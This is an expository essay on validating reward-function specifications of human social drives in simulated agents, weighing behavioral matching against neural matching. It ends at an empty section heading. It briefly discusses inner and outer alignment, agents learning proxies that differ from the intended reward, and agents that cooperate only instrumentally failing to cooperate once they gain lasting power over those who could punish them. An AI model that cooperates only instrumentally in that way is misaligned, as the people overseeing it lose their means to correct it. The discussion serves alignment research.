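# Neural and behavioral matching in the validation of simulated social drives

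## What is being validated, and what counts as a match

A social drive is an innate source of reward or displeasure that depends on other people. Possible examples are pleasure at mutual cooperation and dislike of unfair treatment. To see what follows from a proposed drive, a researcher can simulate it with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring more of it. The researcher writes the drive as the reward function, which is the rule that computes this number, and trains a program on it. The researcher can then place the resulting simulated agent in the same situations as people.

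Behavioral matching means checking that the agent's choices resemble human choices in those situations. Neural-level matching means checking that signals inside the agent resemble measured human brain activity. Brain recordings cost far more than records of choices and are harder to interpret, so it matters whether they add anything once the behavior agrees. Some hold that matching behavior is enough. Others also want the agent's internal functional organization to match, but nothing finer, and still others expect internal comparisons to reveal differences that don't show in behavior. This disagreement is hard to follow until we settle what the comparison is supposed to validate.

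### A brain with a built-in reward function

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has worked out a version of this project in unusual detail. *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part 3 of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, divides the brain in two. In his account, the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are random and useless early in life and become helpful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, whose contents the genome specifies directly. Byrnes compares those contents to "business logic", code that carries out specific practical requirements. In the brain, these include getting goosebumps when cold and starting to reward the cortex for finding food when undernourished.

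The Steering Subsystem sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem, and Byrnes calls the components of this reward function innate drives. In his account, human and squirrel cortexes run loosely similar learning algorithms but end up doing different things largely because their rewards differ. His example, which he admits is oversimplified, is that humans are rewarded for social status and squirrels for burying nuts. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* also endorses this division between the two subsystems, and its author had already proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized cost functions, which are rules that score how well a learner is doing.

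Social drives are harder to explain this way than hunger is. Suppose a friend mentions that somebody finds you attractive. The news triggers an innate reaction, but your understanding of it depends on learned, unlabeled patterns in the cortex, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will store them. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) writes that a solution would look like "legible pseudocode", meaning program steps in near-plain language, and would have to be compatible with observed behavior, evolutionary considerations, and an account of how neurons carry it out. His standard therefore includes neural evidence, but he asks for a plausible account of the implementation, which is a looser requirement than a statistical fit to recordings.

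His main worked example is a "compassion / spite circuit". It begins with a flag that switches on when a person is thinking of another human being. The flag briefly draws attention away from the person's own bodily state. A predictor that normally learns to signal the person's own pleasure or displeasure then responds to how the other person seems to feel. Two further quantities enter: whether the other counts as friend or enemy, and how much momentary arousal the encounter produces, which stands for how much is at stake. In compressed form the rule is roughly

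r = c × a × f × p

where r is the contribution to reward, c is 1 when the flag is on and 0 otherwise, a is arousal, f is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and p is the other person's apparent pleasure (negative for displeasure). A friend's pain makes r negative, which is compassion. An enemy's pain makes it positive, which is schadenfreude. The product is a simplification of Byrnes's diagrams, and he doubts that arousal acts by multiplication alone. He also describes his specific examples as speculative and "oversimplified at best"; a preprint version of 2026 still presents the whole as a sketch.

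A candidate specification is a proposed social drive written precisely enough to serve as a learning agent's reward function. The compassion / spite circuit comes close. But Byrnes leaves the calculation of f to other circuits that he does not work out, so to run the circuit, a programmer would have to invent that calculation.

### From specification to trained agent

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a reward function slot in a learning agent's source code, where programmers can put whatever they like. The researcher puts the candidate specification there, chooses an environment that includes other agents or people, and decides what the agent can perceive. During training, the agent learns a value function, which estimates how much reward a plan will bring, and uses it to choose actions. The researcher then places the trained agent in situations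 for which human data exist and compares the agent with the human data. A careful researcher holds out some of these situations, using them neither to build nor to select the agent, because an agent that matches people in familiar situations may still differ from them in new ones.

An agent's behavior depends on its training environment as well as on the drive it is given. Byrnes argues that the same circuit can produce two rather different temperaments: people crave admiration if it fires mostly when others are attending to them, as in eye contact, and become compassionate if it fires mostly when others are thinking of something else. An agent with the correct human drive could therefore fail a behavioral comparison because it was trained in the wrong environment, and an agent with the wrong drive could pass because its environment compensated for the error.

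One volunteer project has tried to build agents along these lines. *brain like agi project aintelope* (2022) announced a list of more than 60 candidate instincts to implement and test. Its ideal outcome was behavioral, with simulated agents acting as though they had values such as altruism or honesty. The later *aintelope project update* describes work from 2023, including a simulated savanna and agents with several instincts at once. It mentions no comparison with human brain data.

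### Right about people, or faithful to the code

Saying that a simulation "validates" a social drive can mean that people have a drive that works as specified, or that the trained agent pursues what the specification rewards. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, if a specification penalizes unfair treatment but every unfair offer in training comes from the same partner, the agent may learn to refuse that partner and still accept unfair offers from everyone else. The training would have failed, but the specification could still describe humans accurately. An agent can also learn to pursue exactly what a specification rewards when humans have no such drive.

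In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), part 10 of the *Intro* series, Byrnes defines inner alignment as agreement between the agent's learned value function and the reward that a plan would actually bring. Outer alignment concerns whether the reward code captures what the designer intended, which may be something other than a copy of a person. In the *Notes*, he recommends leaving schadenfreude and the urge to pick fights out of artificial agents. An agent built that way could be perfectly aligned in both senses and still be a deliberately inaccurate model of people.

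The two claims need different evidence. A developer can read the agent's reward code and run it on any situation, but has to infer the human reward function. Human choices and brain recordings are therefore evidence about whether the specification is right about people. They can't settle whether the agent learned to pursue its reward. To find that out, the developer has to inspect the agent's value function, its internal signals, and its behavior in new situations. Comparing the agent's signals with human ones tests both claims at once, so a poor match could come from a wrong specification or from bad training. The developer needs to rule out bad training before blaming the specification.

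The division is less clear when the reward depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes notes that such rewards can blur the line between inner and outer alignment, and his account of human social instincts relies on them. In the formula above, p comes from a learned predictor. The developer can see from the code that a friend's apparent pleasure brings reward, but has to examine the trained agent to find out what it has learned to treat as a pleased friend.

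### A behavioral target: refusing low offers

In the ultimatum game, for example, one player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who wants only to maximize the payoff accepts every offer above zero, as *Game Theory Paradigm* explains, and a proposer with the same aim offers as little as possible. But according to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders*, real proposers tend to offer 30 to 50 percent of the sum, whatever its size, and real responders tend to reject offers below about 30 percent. Since rejecting an offer costs responders money, they must be motivated by something other than the money in that round.

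A dislike of unfair treatment would be enough. Suppose the reward for accepting is the money received minus β times the shortfall from an equal split, and the reward for rejecting is zero. With 10 dollars on the table and β set to 1.5, accepting 2 dollars gives 2 − 1.5 × 3 = −2.5, so the agent rejects. Accepting 3 dollars gives 0, and accepting 4 gives 2.5. An agent that learns this reward well refuses everything under 30 percent and accepts everything above, and this threshold stays the same when the stakes change.

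But a specification with no unfairness term can produce the same refusals. When the same two people play repeated rounds, the responder's acceptance rate typically influences what the proposer offers next. An agent that values only money could therefore learn to refuse low offers to get better ones later. In repeated play, it would match the behavioral target without having the social drive.

The usual neural counterpart of the behavior is activity in the anterior insula, a region of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain. Unfair offers typically raise this activity in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygenation. *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game* found this increase in 68 people, though other regions had stronger peaks. In *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity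 in an ultimatum game*, the insula also responded when people rejected fair offers or accepted unfair ones, so its activity does not reflect unfairness alone. If Byrnes is right about the brain, the drives are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the insula, being cortex, is part of the Learning Subsystem. Insula activity would then reflect both a drive and a lifetime of learning, and a match to it would support a claim about the drive only indirectly.

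### Levels and grades of match

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyze a system: what it computes (the computational level), by what algorithm (the algorithmic level), and in what physical form (the implementation level). For the responder, the computational level covers which offers it accepts and which it rejects. The algorithmic level covers how it decides, for instance by subtracting a penalty for unfairness or by consulting a learned estimate of what a tough reputation earns. The implementation level covers neurons and their connections or, in the agent's case, computer hardware.

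*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) assigns behavioral tests to the computational level and comparisons of internal representations to the algorithmic level. This division works for a whole person or agent, but it is awkward for a social drive because a reward function is itself a rule from inputs to outputs. The formula for r describes what the Steering Subsystem computes, but at the level of the person it is one step in the algorithm behind a choice. Two theorists who both ask for "a match at the computational level" could therefore be asking for different things.

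An internal match can be more or less demanding, and three grades are worth keeping apart.

At the single-signal level, the researcher takes one quantity from the agent, such as the unfairness penalty for each offer, and checks whether activity in one brain region rises and falls with it. Researchers also often use the prediction error, which is the reward received or newly expected minus the reward previously expected.

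Matching patterns of representation means comparing many units at once. One method, representational similarity analysis, measures how differently the agent's units respond to each pair of situations, does the same for the brain recordings, and compares the two sets of differences. The resulting similarity score measures how closely the model's internal activity corresponds to the brain's. No two people's brains respond identically, so it is not obvious how high the score should be. Feather and colleagues propose that a model should differ from a brain by no more than one brain differs from another. Part of their criterion is a statistical test, which a model passes if the test detects no difference between the model-to-brain distances and the brain-to-brain distances. Such a test can miss a real difference when there are few subjects, so passing it is stronger evidence in a large sample.

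Wiring, meaning which groups of cells exist and which connect to which, is the most demanding grade of match. It is also the grade that specifications like Byrnes's constrain least. His circuit contains an intermediate variable for the other person's apparent pleasure, and he says in a footnote that this might correspond to one group of cells in the hypothalamus, two groups that inhibit each other, or no separate group at all. All of these would implement the same pseudocode, so an agent could differ from the brain in wiring and still have the drive right. The difference would then be an incidental detail of the brain's implementation. (Philosophers call the claim that different physical mechanisms can carry out one psychological function multiple realizability.) Wiring can still help locate a drive. To find the "thinking of another person" flag, Byrnes suggests starting from an innate face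 detector and examining, one by one, the cell groups it feeds into.

### What it means for neural data to add something

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives "adds" an exact meaning. Let H1 be the hypothesis that people have an innate dislike of unfair treatment, and H2 the hypothesis that they care only about money and have learned that refusing low offers pays. Let B be the behavioral result and N the neural one. Then

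posterior odds = prior odds × P(B|H1)/P(B|H2) × P(N|H1,B)/P(N|H2,B)

The prior odds are how much more probable H1 was than H2 before any data. P(B|H1) is the probability of seeing the behavior if H1 is true. The first ratio measures the evidence from behavior, and the last measures the evidence from neural data. The last ratio equals 1 when both hypotheses predict the same signal, in which case the neural data leaves the odds unchanged.

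In an example with invented numbers, the odds start even, and B, the refusal of low offers in repeated play, has probability 0.8 under either hypothesis. The behavioral ratio is 1, so the odds stay even. N, a rise in anterior insula activity at low offers, has probability 0.9 under H1 but only 0.6 under H2. The neural ratio is therefore 1.5, and the probability of H1 rises from 50 to 60 percent. But a defender of H2 may reply that a low offer also disappoints someone who cares only about money, and that the insula should respond to that too. If the reply is right and N also has probability 0.9 under H2, the ratio drops to 1, however strong or repeatable the insula response may be.

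Better behavioral evidence can move the odds as well. In a single round with a stranger, refusing brings no later reward, so H2 might give refusals a probability of only 0.2, against 0.8 under H1. The behavioral ratio is then 4, more than the scanner achieved. (The figure for H2 should perhaps be higher, since habits from ordinary life could carry over into a single round.)

The B in the last ratio matters because neural data has to discriminate between the hypotheses once the behavior has been taken into account. If insula activity only tracked whether a person was about to reject the offer, it would look like good evidence for H1 on its own, but it would add nothing for a researcher who had already seen the rejection.

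Simulated agents can help estimate these probabilities. A researcher can train one agent on each hypothesis and use their internal signals as the two predictions, provided there is some prior reason to pair a given signal with a given brain region. A close fit between the first agent and the brain bears only on P(N|H1,B), the numerator of the ratio. Estimating the denominator requires the second agent, and if that agent fits the insula data equally well, the odds remain what they were given the behavioral data alone.

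## The view that behavior is enough if the tests are broad

For two decades, economists have argued about whether brain data can help them choose between theories of human choice. Their usual method, revealed preference, is to infer what people want from what they choose. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known argument for relying on choices alone. Its argument also applies to a candidate specification whose purpose is to reproduce human choices, although the paper is not about social drives.

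### Choices as the only evidence

A standard economic model assumes that people choose as if they were maximizing utility, a number that ranks their options. It does not assume that the brain calculates this number. Economists and neuroscientists can therefore use the same term for different things. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of lecture slides by Pesendorfer, gives the example of risk aversion. For a neuroscientist, it may be a fear response that begins in the amygdala. For an economist, it is a pattern in the gambles a person accepts and rejects, and no discovery about the amygdala can show that the pattern is absent. A commentator at Econlib (2006), though critical of the essay, found this point sensible, since a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

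Gul and Pesendorfer then consider a new theory of choice prompted by brain scans. If the theory predicts choices that the old one did not, economists can test it by observing those choices. If it predicts the same choices, the change is "vacuous". Either way, they write, the evidence that motivated the theory "becomes irrelevant" once economists have identified its testable implications. (The economist Noah Smith quotes the full passage in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (Noahpinion, 2015).) *Foundations of Neuroeconomics* calls their reasoning the Behavioral Sufficiency argument, because it treats behavioral data as both necessary and sufficient for judging a theory.

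Neuroscience still has a role under this argument. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that psychological insights can inspire economic models and that behavioral experiments can challenge a model's assumptions. They object only to using brain data directly to reject a model. By this standard, a researcher could read that unfair offers activate the insula, add an unfairness penalty to an agent's reward function, and then keep or drop the penalty depending on how well the agent's choices match people's.

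Gul and Pesendorfer can also accept talk of motives, as long as behavior defines them. Pesendorfer's slides give the example of a preference for flexibility, which the economist David Kreps formalized in 1979. Someone with this preference never ranks a menu of options below a shorter menu drawn from it. A social drive could be defined the same way. An intrinsic dislike of unfairness, for instance, might be a disposition to refuse low offers even when refusing can't affect any later offer and nobody will learn of it. To find out whether people have the drive under that definition, a researcher needs to observe more choices.

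Gul and Pesendorfer would judge H1 (an innate dislike of unfair treatment) and H2 (a learned way to earn more money) by the choices they predict. If the predictions differ in some situation, they would want researchers to observe people in that situation. If the predictions never differ, they would see nothing left to decide.

### What the critics dispute

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists study pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, two theories can predict the same choices but differ on what the person wants. Dietrich and List think beliefs and desires are real and that, as with electrons, scientists have good indirect reasons to posit them even though they can't observe them directly. They also see no reason to fix the permitted evidence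 in advance, since microscopes and other instruments have repeatedly made new things observable.

This supports asking what someone's motive is, but doesn't show that a brain scan could answer the question. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economic behavior shouldn't be explained by brain processes. In their view, "mind" is a psychological notion, "brain" is a physiological one, and a theory of choice should be about the mind.

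Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that choices are not sufficient evidence. For any finite set of options, one could record what a person would choose from each possible menu, then build a machine that reads the menu and prints the recorded choice. No choice from these menus could distinguish the machine from the person. Schipper concludes that economists already rely on other evidence, since they ascribe welfare to people and hesitate to ascribe it to machines. For a simulated agent, the construction shows that a perfect behavioral match is possible without any drive. A defender of behavioral testing can answer that the machine has no recorded choice for a menu outside its table. That is a good answer, but the test then depends on which situations the researcher holds out.

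The economist Douglas Bernheim takes a middle position. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, writes x for the conditions that economists normally record, such as prices and income, ω for the conditions they don't record, z for neural activity, and y for the choice. Then

z = Z(x, ω) and y = Y(z, x, ω), so y = f(x, ω)

An economist wants to know how choices, y, depend on x. If two neural theories with different Z and Y imply the same dependence, the economist has no need to decide between them. If they imply different ones, ordinary data on x and y could in principle decide between them. This is Gul and Pesendorfer's dilemma in symbols, and Bernheim finds much of it persuasive. He compares the mind to a Russian doll, in which every mechanism that scientists open up contains another, and asks whether good economics requires string theory. But he thinks brain data might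 still help, because the ordinary data that would settle a question are sometimes unavailable and economists rarely get to collect them under ideal conditions.

Colin Camerer, a behavioral economist at Caltech, gives more weight to this practical point. In *The case for mindful economics*, he observes that about a dozen theories can explain ambiguity aversion, the reluctance to bet when the odds are unknown. Economists could distinguish between them by working out what each implies for contracts, asset prices and so on, but this takes a lot of work. Camerer proposes using neural plausibility to shorten the list.

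Camerer also describes a case in which brain data predicted a number that economists normally estimate from choices. He and his colleagues scanned people while they made bets and found that those with less ambiguity aversion had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Extending the trend to zero activity gave an ambiguity-aversion parameter of 0.85 for people with damage to that region. When the researchers later estimated the parameter from such patients' choices, they got 0.82. How impressive the match is depends on how precise the two estimates were, but it is at least a counterexample to the claim that a physiological examination can't reveal a preference parameter. The researchers still needed data on choices, both to establish the trend and to check the prediction.

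### Changing the game to separate motives

The practical version of the behavioral view, which doesn't depend on how economics is defined, holds that motives behind the same choices in one game will produce different choices when the game changes. For social drives, the most important distinction is between intrinsic cooperation, which a person or agent finds rewarding in itself, and instrumental cooperation, which they choose only because it brings other rewards later. Experimenters have distinguished the two by measuring only choices.

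*Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) used a repeated veto game. In each period, two players see a pair of payoffs, one for each of them. Each payoff is between −100 and 100, and their sum is between 0 and 100. The players receive these payoffs if both approve, and nothing if either vetoes. A player who approves a loss of 20 so that the partner can gain 70 is doing the partner a favor.

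Such favors could come from altruism, from gratitude, or from an expectation of favors in return. Altruists should accept a loss more readily when the partner stands to gain more. Grateful players should accept a loss more readily when the partner has been kind before. Players who expect favors in return should accept any loss up to some fixed limit, whatever the partner gains, and no loss in a period they know to be the last.

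The 132 subjects, all students at New York University, each played ten rounds. A round lasted at least six periods and then had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each further period. The experimenters announced the last period of every round to 60 of the students. Cabral and colleagues then estimated what influenced each student's decisions. Setting aside any effect of past kindness, only their own payoff had a statistically significant effect for 98 students (74.2 percent). Another 26 also responded to the partner's payoff, and 8 fit neither description. The researchers estimated that 3.7 percent of students took past kindness into account. About 94 percent of decisions were consistent with each student having a single cutoff, refusing every larger loss and accepting every smaller one. The average cutoff was about −19 for students who kept the same partner throughout and between −10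 and −13 for those who changed partners each round. The researchers calculated a cutoff of −27 for the selfish equilibrium.

These results count against altruism that grows with the other person's gain, but they are weaker evidence against intrinsic cooperation in general. An agent that receives a fixed reward of 15 for doing any favor would accept every loss smaller than 15, regardless of what its partner gains, so it would have a sharp cutoff like a selfish investor's. Only the announced last period would distinguish the two, because only the agent with the fixed reward would keep doing favors then. The statistical test could also miss weak altruism, because it relied on roughly a hundred decisions per student. In the abstract of the published version, Cabral and colleagues (2014) still favor the selfish explanation but add that past kindness affects behavior in a subtler way.

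When people know which round of a repeated game is the last, cooperation often collapses near the end. They may have been cooperating for strategic reasons all along, or they may be happy to cooperate with a cooperative partner but expect the partner to stop. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Its 180 subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. One player moved first. In the main treatment, the second player stated in advance what they would do in four cases, depending on whether the first player had cooperated and whether the round was the last.

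A second player who returns cooperation even in the last round can't be doing it only for future gain. One who returns it in every round except the last is cooperating strategically. Fear of the partner's defection can't explain why this player stops, because the player is choosing how to respond to a partner who has already cooperated. Reuben and Suetens found that most cooperation was strategic and that individuals stuck fairly consistently to one type of strategy. Subjects in control treatments, who made their choices in the ordinary way, behaved similarly.

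The strategic cooperation in this experiment still depended on a belief that some players cooperate for non-strategic reasons. As an invented example, suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and defecting on a cooperator pays the defector 5. Purely selfish players who know each other to be selfish can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50 percent. Reuben and Suetens kept the chance below the corresponding threshold in all their treatments, so a selfish player had reason to cooperate only if the partner might be someone who returns cooperation for its own sake.

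Another study by Reuben and Suetens, *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, casts doubt on the label "strategic." It used games in which returning cooperation until the last round costs a selfish player money, whatever that player believes about the partner. This was still one of the most common cooperative strategies. So a person can stop cooperating in the last round, as someone cooperating only for profit would, even though the earlier cooperation was unprofitable. Perhaps these subjects miscalculated, or brought habits from ordinary life into the laboratory. A defender of behavioral testing can fairly reply that a change in payoffs was enough to expose the problem, but the choices identify the subjects' strategy more clearly than the reward that motivated it.

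Experimenters can also hide from subjects that they will meet again, instead of telling them when their interaction will end. In *You always meet twice*, pairs played two rounds of a trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. Some pairs knew from the start that they would play again, while others were surprised by the second round. When nobody expects a second round, generosity in the first can't be an investment in it. Subjects expected their partners to reciprocate instrumentally, for future gain, and they rewarded intrinsic reciprocity, which is done for its own sake.

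All of these manipulations are easy to repeat with simulated agents, but the researcher has to make sure that the agent can use the information. If the last round was never announced in training, an agent that values only money may keep cooperating when it is announced, because it has not learned what the announcement means.

### How much behavior reveals about a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning, the task of finding an agent's reward function from its behavior, is the mathematical version of this problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for it in 2000 and pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, since it makes no action better than another. Many less trivial reward functions can also fit the behavior observed in one environment.

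A small example shows why, and also why a second environment helps. Let cooperating cost 1 dollar now and bring 3 dollars in the next round. The discount factor γ is the weight that an agent gives to a reward one round away. Agent A values each dollar at 1 and gets an additional 1.5 for the act of cooperating, while agent B values only the dollars. Compared with defecting, cooperation is worth

A: 1.5 − 1 + 3γ
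B: −1 + 3γ

With γ at 0.5, these are 2 and 0.5, so both agents cooperate and an observer who sees only their choices can't tell them apart. With γ at 0.1, they are 0.8 and −0.7, and only A cooperates. An experimenter can't reset a person's discount factor but can change the chance that the game continues. Cabral and colleagues note that this has the same effect on a risk-neutral player. Announcing the last round reduces the weight on the future to zero. A then has 0.5 and B has −1.

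Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh generalized this idea in 2016. They showed that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from one situation to the next can recover an agent's reward function as fully as any behavior allows. The differences that behavior can't reveal never change which action is best. For example, if one agent's rewards are all twice another's, the same action is best for both in every environment.

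In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch obtained a related result for agents whose choices are partly random, with better actions more probable. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and let λ measure how random its choices are. The rewards consistent with its behavior in one environment are then all those of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

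where s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what that situation might be, and v assigns a number to each situation. In a single environment the observer can choose v freely, and every choice gives a different reward function that fits the behavior perfectly. Now suppose the observer watches the same agent with a different discount factor, or in an environment where actions have different consequences. The second environment gives a second formula with its own v, and both formulas must produce the same r. That yields one equation for every combination of situation and action, with only two unknown numbers per situation. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added to every value. Watching the agent twice in the same environment adds nothing.

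The results depend on conditions that are much easier to meet with programs than with people. The reward function has to stay the same across environments. But on Byrnes's account, social rewards depend on what a person is thinking about, and telling people they will never meet their partner again may well change how they think of the partner. The observer also has to know what consequences the agent expects from its actions and how heavily it discounts the future.

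The hardest condition to meet is that the observer knows how the agent gets from rewards to choices. In a 2018 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined what happens without that knowledge. A planner that always picks the best action for some reward behaves the same in every environment as one that always picks the worst action for the opposite reward, so no further test can separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because some of the wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. The observer needs assumptions about how people reason, and observation alone can't supply them.

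Smith raises a milder version of the same difficulty in Noahpinion. Stock prices depend on both investors' preferences and their expectations, so when prices swing more than seems reasonable, price data can't show which is responsible. Smith suggests that surveys of expectations could help, and perhaps someday brain scans as well. Social behavior similarly depends on what people want from each other and what they expect each other to do. Reuben and Suetens dealt with this problem without brain scans by letting the second player respond to a known move.

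Validation is also an easier problem than recovering a reward function from scratch. The researcher has a short list of candidate specifications, trains an agent on each with a known learning algorithm, and needs only a situation in which the agents behave differently. Human choices in that situation are then evidence for one candidate over another, though they can't show that the right candidate was on the list.

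### Predicting choices and building for new situations

Bernheim describes the traditional aim of this kind of economics as finding out how choices depend on things like prices, taxes and income. An economist who wants to know how a sales tax affects purchases can usually find people who have already faced such a tax, and can correct the estimate when new data arrive. But an agent that is given a social drive and then put to use will meet situations that no test included, and it may act in them before anyone has collected human choices for comparison.

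Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that their argument already covers this. If two specifications would lead to different actions in some future situation, they make different predictions about choices and so are not equivalent. This is correct, but "behavior is enough" then becomes a claim about every choice a person or agent could ever make, and the developer has only a finite record of past choices. Two specifications can agree on that whole record and still differ in a new situation that matters.

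Camerer's example of new products comes closer to the developer's position. Regulators deciding whether to allow a new kind of food have no data on how much of it people buy. He suggests that a neural model of preference might improve on extrapolation from similar products, and he cites the patients with brain damage as one case in which something like this worked. Looking back in 2015 on ten years of debate, Smith found Gul and Pesendorfer's logic unconvincing but could think of little that neuroscience had contributed to economics. He concluded that their warnings about the difficulty of connecting the two fields had so far proved correct.

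Given that record, a developer with a limited budget has good reason to spend it first on better behavioral tests. Broad testing here means choosing situations in which the remaining candidates predict different behavior, as H1 and H2 do for a single round with a stranger. Amin and Singh also showed that an experimenter limited to a fixed set of environments can come close to the best possible plan by repeatedly choosing the most informative one.

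Instrumental cooperation should fail most completely, and an intrinsic drive would matter most, when one party gains lasting power over everyone who could reward or punish it. A developer can simulate this situation for an agent in an afternoon, but nobody can stage it with human subjects. Experimenters can offer people only weak substitutes, such as a dictator game, in which one player divides a small sum and the other has no say. Bernheim keeps an open mind about brain data because the ordinary data are sometimes unavailable, and that reason is stronger here than in the case of sales taxes.

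## The view that only functional organization should match

People who hold this view think an agent has a social drive if its internal states stand in the right causal relations to each other, to what the agent perceives, and to what it does, regardless of what the states are made of or where they are. Schipper's lookup machine matches a person's recorded choices, but they would say it has no social drive because nothing inside it functions as a preference. This requirement is stricter than behavioral matching, but it leaves out much of what brain recordings measure.

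### One function, many physical forms

The argument began as an objection to the theory that mental states are brain states in the way water is H2O. In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that mammals, reptiles and mollusks can all be hungry or in pain, although their brains are very different. Polger (2024) explains in *Multiple Realizability* that, if so, we shouldn't expect mental states to correspond one to one with brain states, as water does with H2O. Putnam suggested that pain is instead a functional state of the whole organism.

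He defined functional organization by a table that lists, for every combination of an internal state and a set of sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and each movement. Two systems with the same table have the same functional organization, even if one consists of neurons and the other of silicon. Matching the table is more demanding than matching behavior because the table also includes the changes from one internal state to the next. Schipper's machine never changes state, so it can't share a table with a person who is still angry about the last offer when the next one arrives.

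Jerry Fodor extended Putnam's argument to other sciences in 1974. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, quote his main example. Economists can state general laws about monetary exchange even though people pay with wampum, dollar bills, or signed checks. Fodor thought it would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if a single physical kind covered all of these payments. The laws could be true, and economists could confirm them, even if no such kind existed.

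The same reasoning applies to a simulated agent. A dislike of unfairness is a functional state: perceiving an unfair division triggers it, it makes accepting less rewarding, and through learning it affects later plans. If different physical systems can have such a state, an agent could have it even if none of its signals resembled activity in the human insula. The agent's signals could also resemble insula activity for reasons unrelated to the drive, because recordings reflect blood supply, the number of cells that respond to each quantity, and everything else the region does. Comparing the two therefore can't prove whether the agent has the drive.

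But evidence can be useful without being proof, and we can't tell from multiple realizability alone how often agents with the wrong drive would also match.

### Similar output from different circuits

The best-known biological example is a small circuit in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach. Several types of neuron fire bursts in turn, in a repeating cycle called the pyloric rhythm. The model in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reduces the circuit to three cells and seven inhibitory synapses. A modeler still has many quantities to set, because each cell has several kinds of ion channel. The version in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) has 31. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reported in 2004 that very different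 settings can produce similar rhythms.

Later simulations measured this variety. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of model circuits whose bursts all began and ended in the same order, yet seven of the 15 network parameters ranged over more than 94 percent of their permitted values. The sample was too small to show how the parameters compensated for one another. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports a two- to sixfold range in real crabs for many of the parameters that matter to the rhythm.

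These results are good evidence that an agent needn't copy the strength of each connection. They are weaker evidence that it could use a different algorithm, since the model circuits kept the same cell types and, in the 2026 set, the same firing order. Parameter differences that are incidental in ordinary conditions can also matter outside them. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) notes that injecting current into a rhythmic network can expose how strongly its neurons influence each other. Marder found that crabs cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but that extreme changes make the rhythm break down and reveal how the animals differ.

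Prairie voles provide an example closer to social drives. These rodents form pair bonds, which are lasting attachments to a mate, and researchers test for them by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger. For years, the evidence suggested that bonding required oxytocin. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (2026) recounts that infusing oxytocin into the brains of females without ovaries gave them a preference for their partner, and that adding a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented it. Berendzen and colleagues then used the gene-editing method CRISPR to produce voles without the oxytocin receptor. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, a review from the same group, reports that both males and females still preferred their partners when tested after a week of living together.

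A researcher who required every pair-bonding animal to have a working oxytocin receptor would have concluded that these voles don't pair-bond. It is unclear what, if anything, took the receptor's place. Other signals may have taken over during development, in which case the receptor could still be important for pair bonding in an ordinary adult. The test measures a preference, so it can't show that the motive behind it stayed the same.

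Some components are harder to do without. In mice, deleting a receptor for the related hormone vasopressin impairs social recognition, and restoring it in one region, the lateral septum, repairs the deficit. But according to *Nonlinear and sex-specific effects of V1aR deletion on juvenile social behavior* (2026), the same deletion has more complicated effects in Syrian hamsters.

Even within a species, males and females can produce the same behavior through different processes, which *Neuroendocrine-Immune Crosstalk Shapes Sex-Specific Brain Development* calls a compensatory sex difference. Parental care is a likely example. *Plasticity in parental behavior and vasopressin* (2023) points out that mammalian fathers don't go through pregnancy, so the hormonal basis of their care can differ greatly from that of mothers. *Sexually dimorphic role for vasopressin in the development of social play*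 (Paul, Terranova and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier drug experiments from the same laboratory, which suggested that vasopressin's influence on play in young rats depends on both sex and brain region. If human drives vary in this way, the average brain response of a mixed-sex group could blend two ways of producing the same drive, and an agent that matched this average would then not resemble any actual person.

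### How a selection rule can reward the wrong agent

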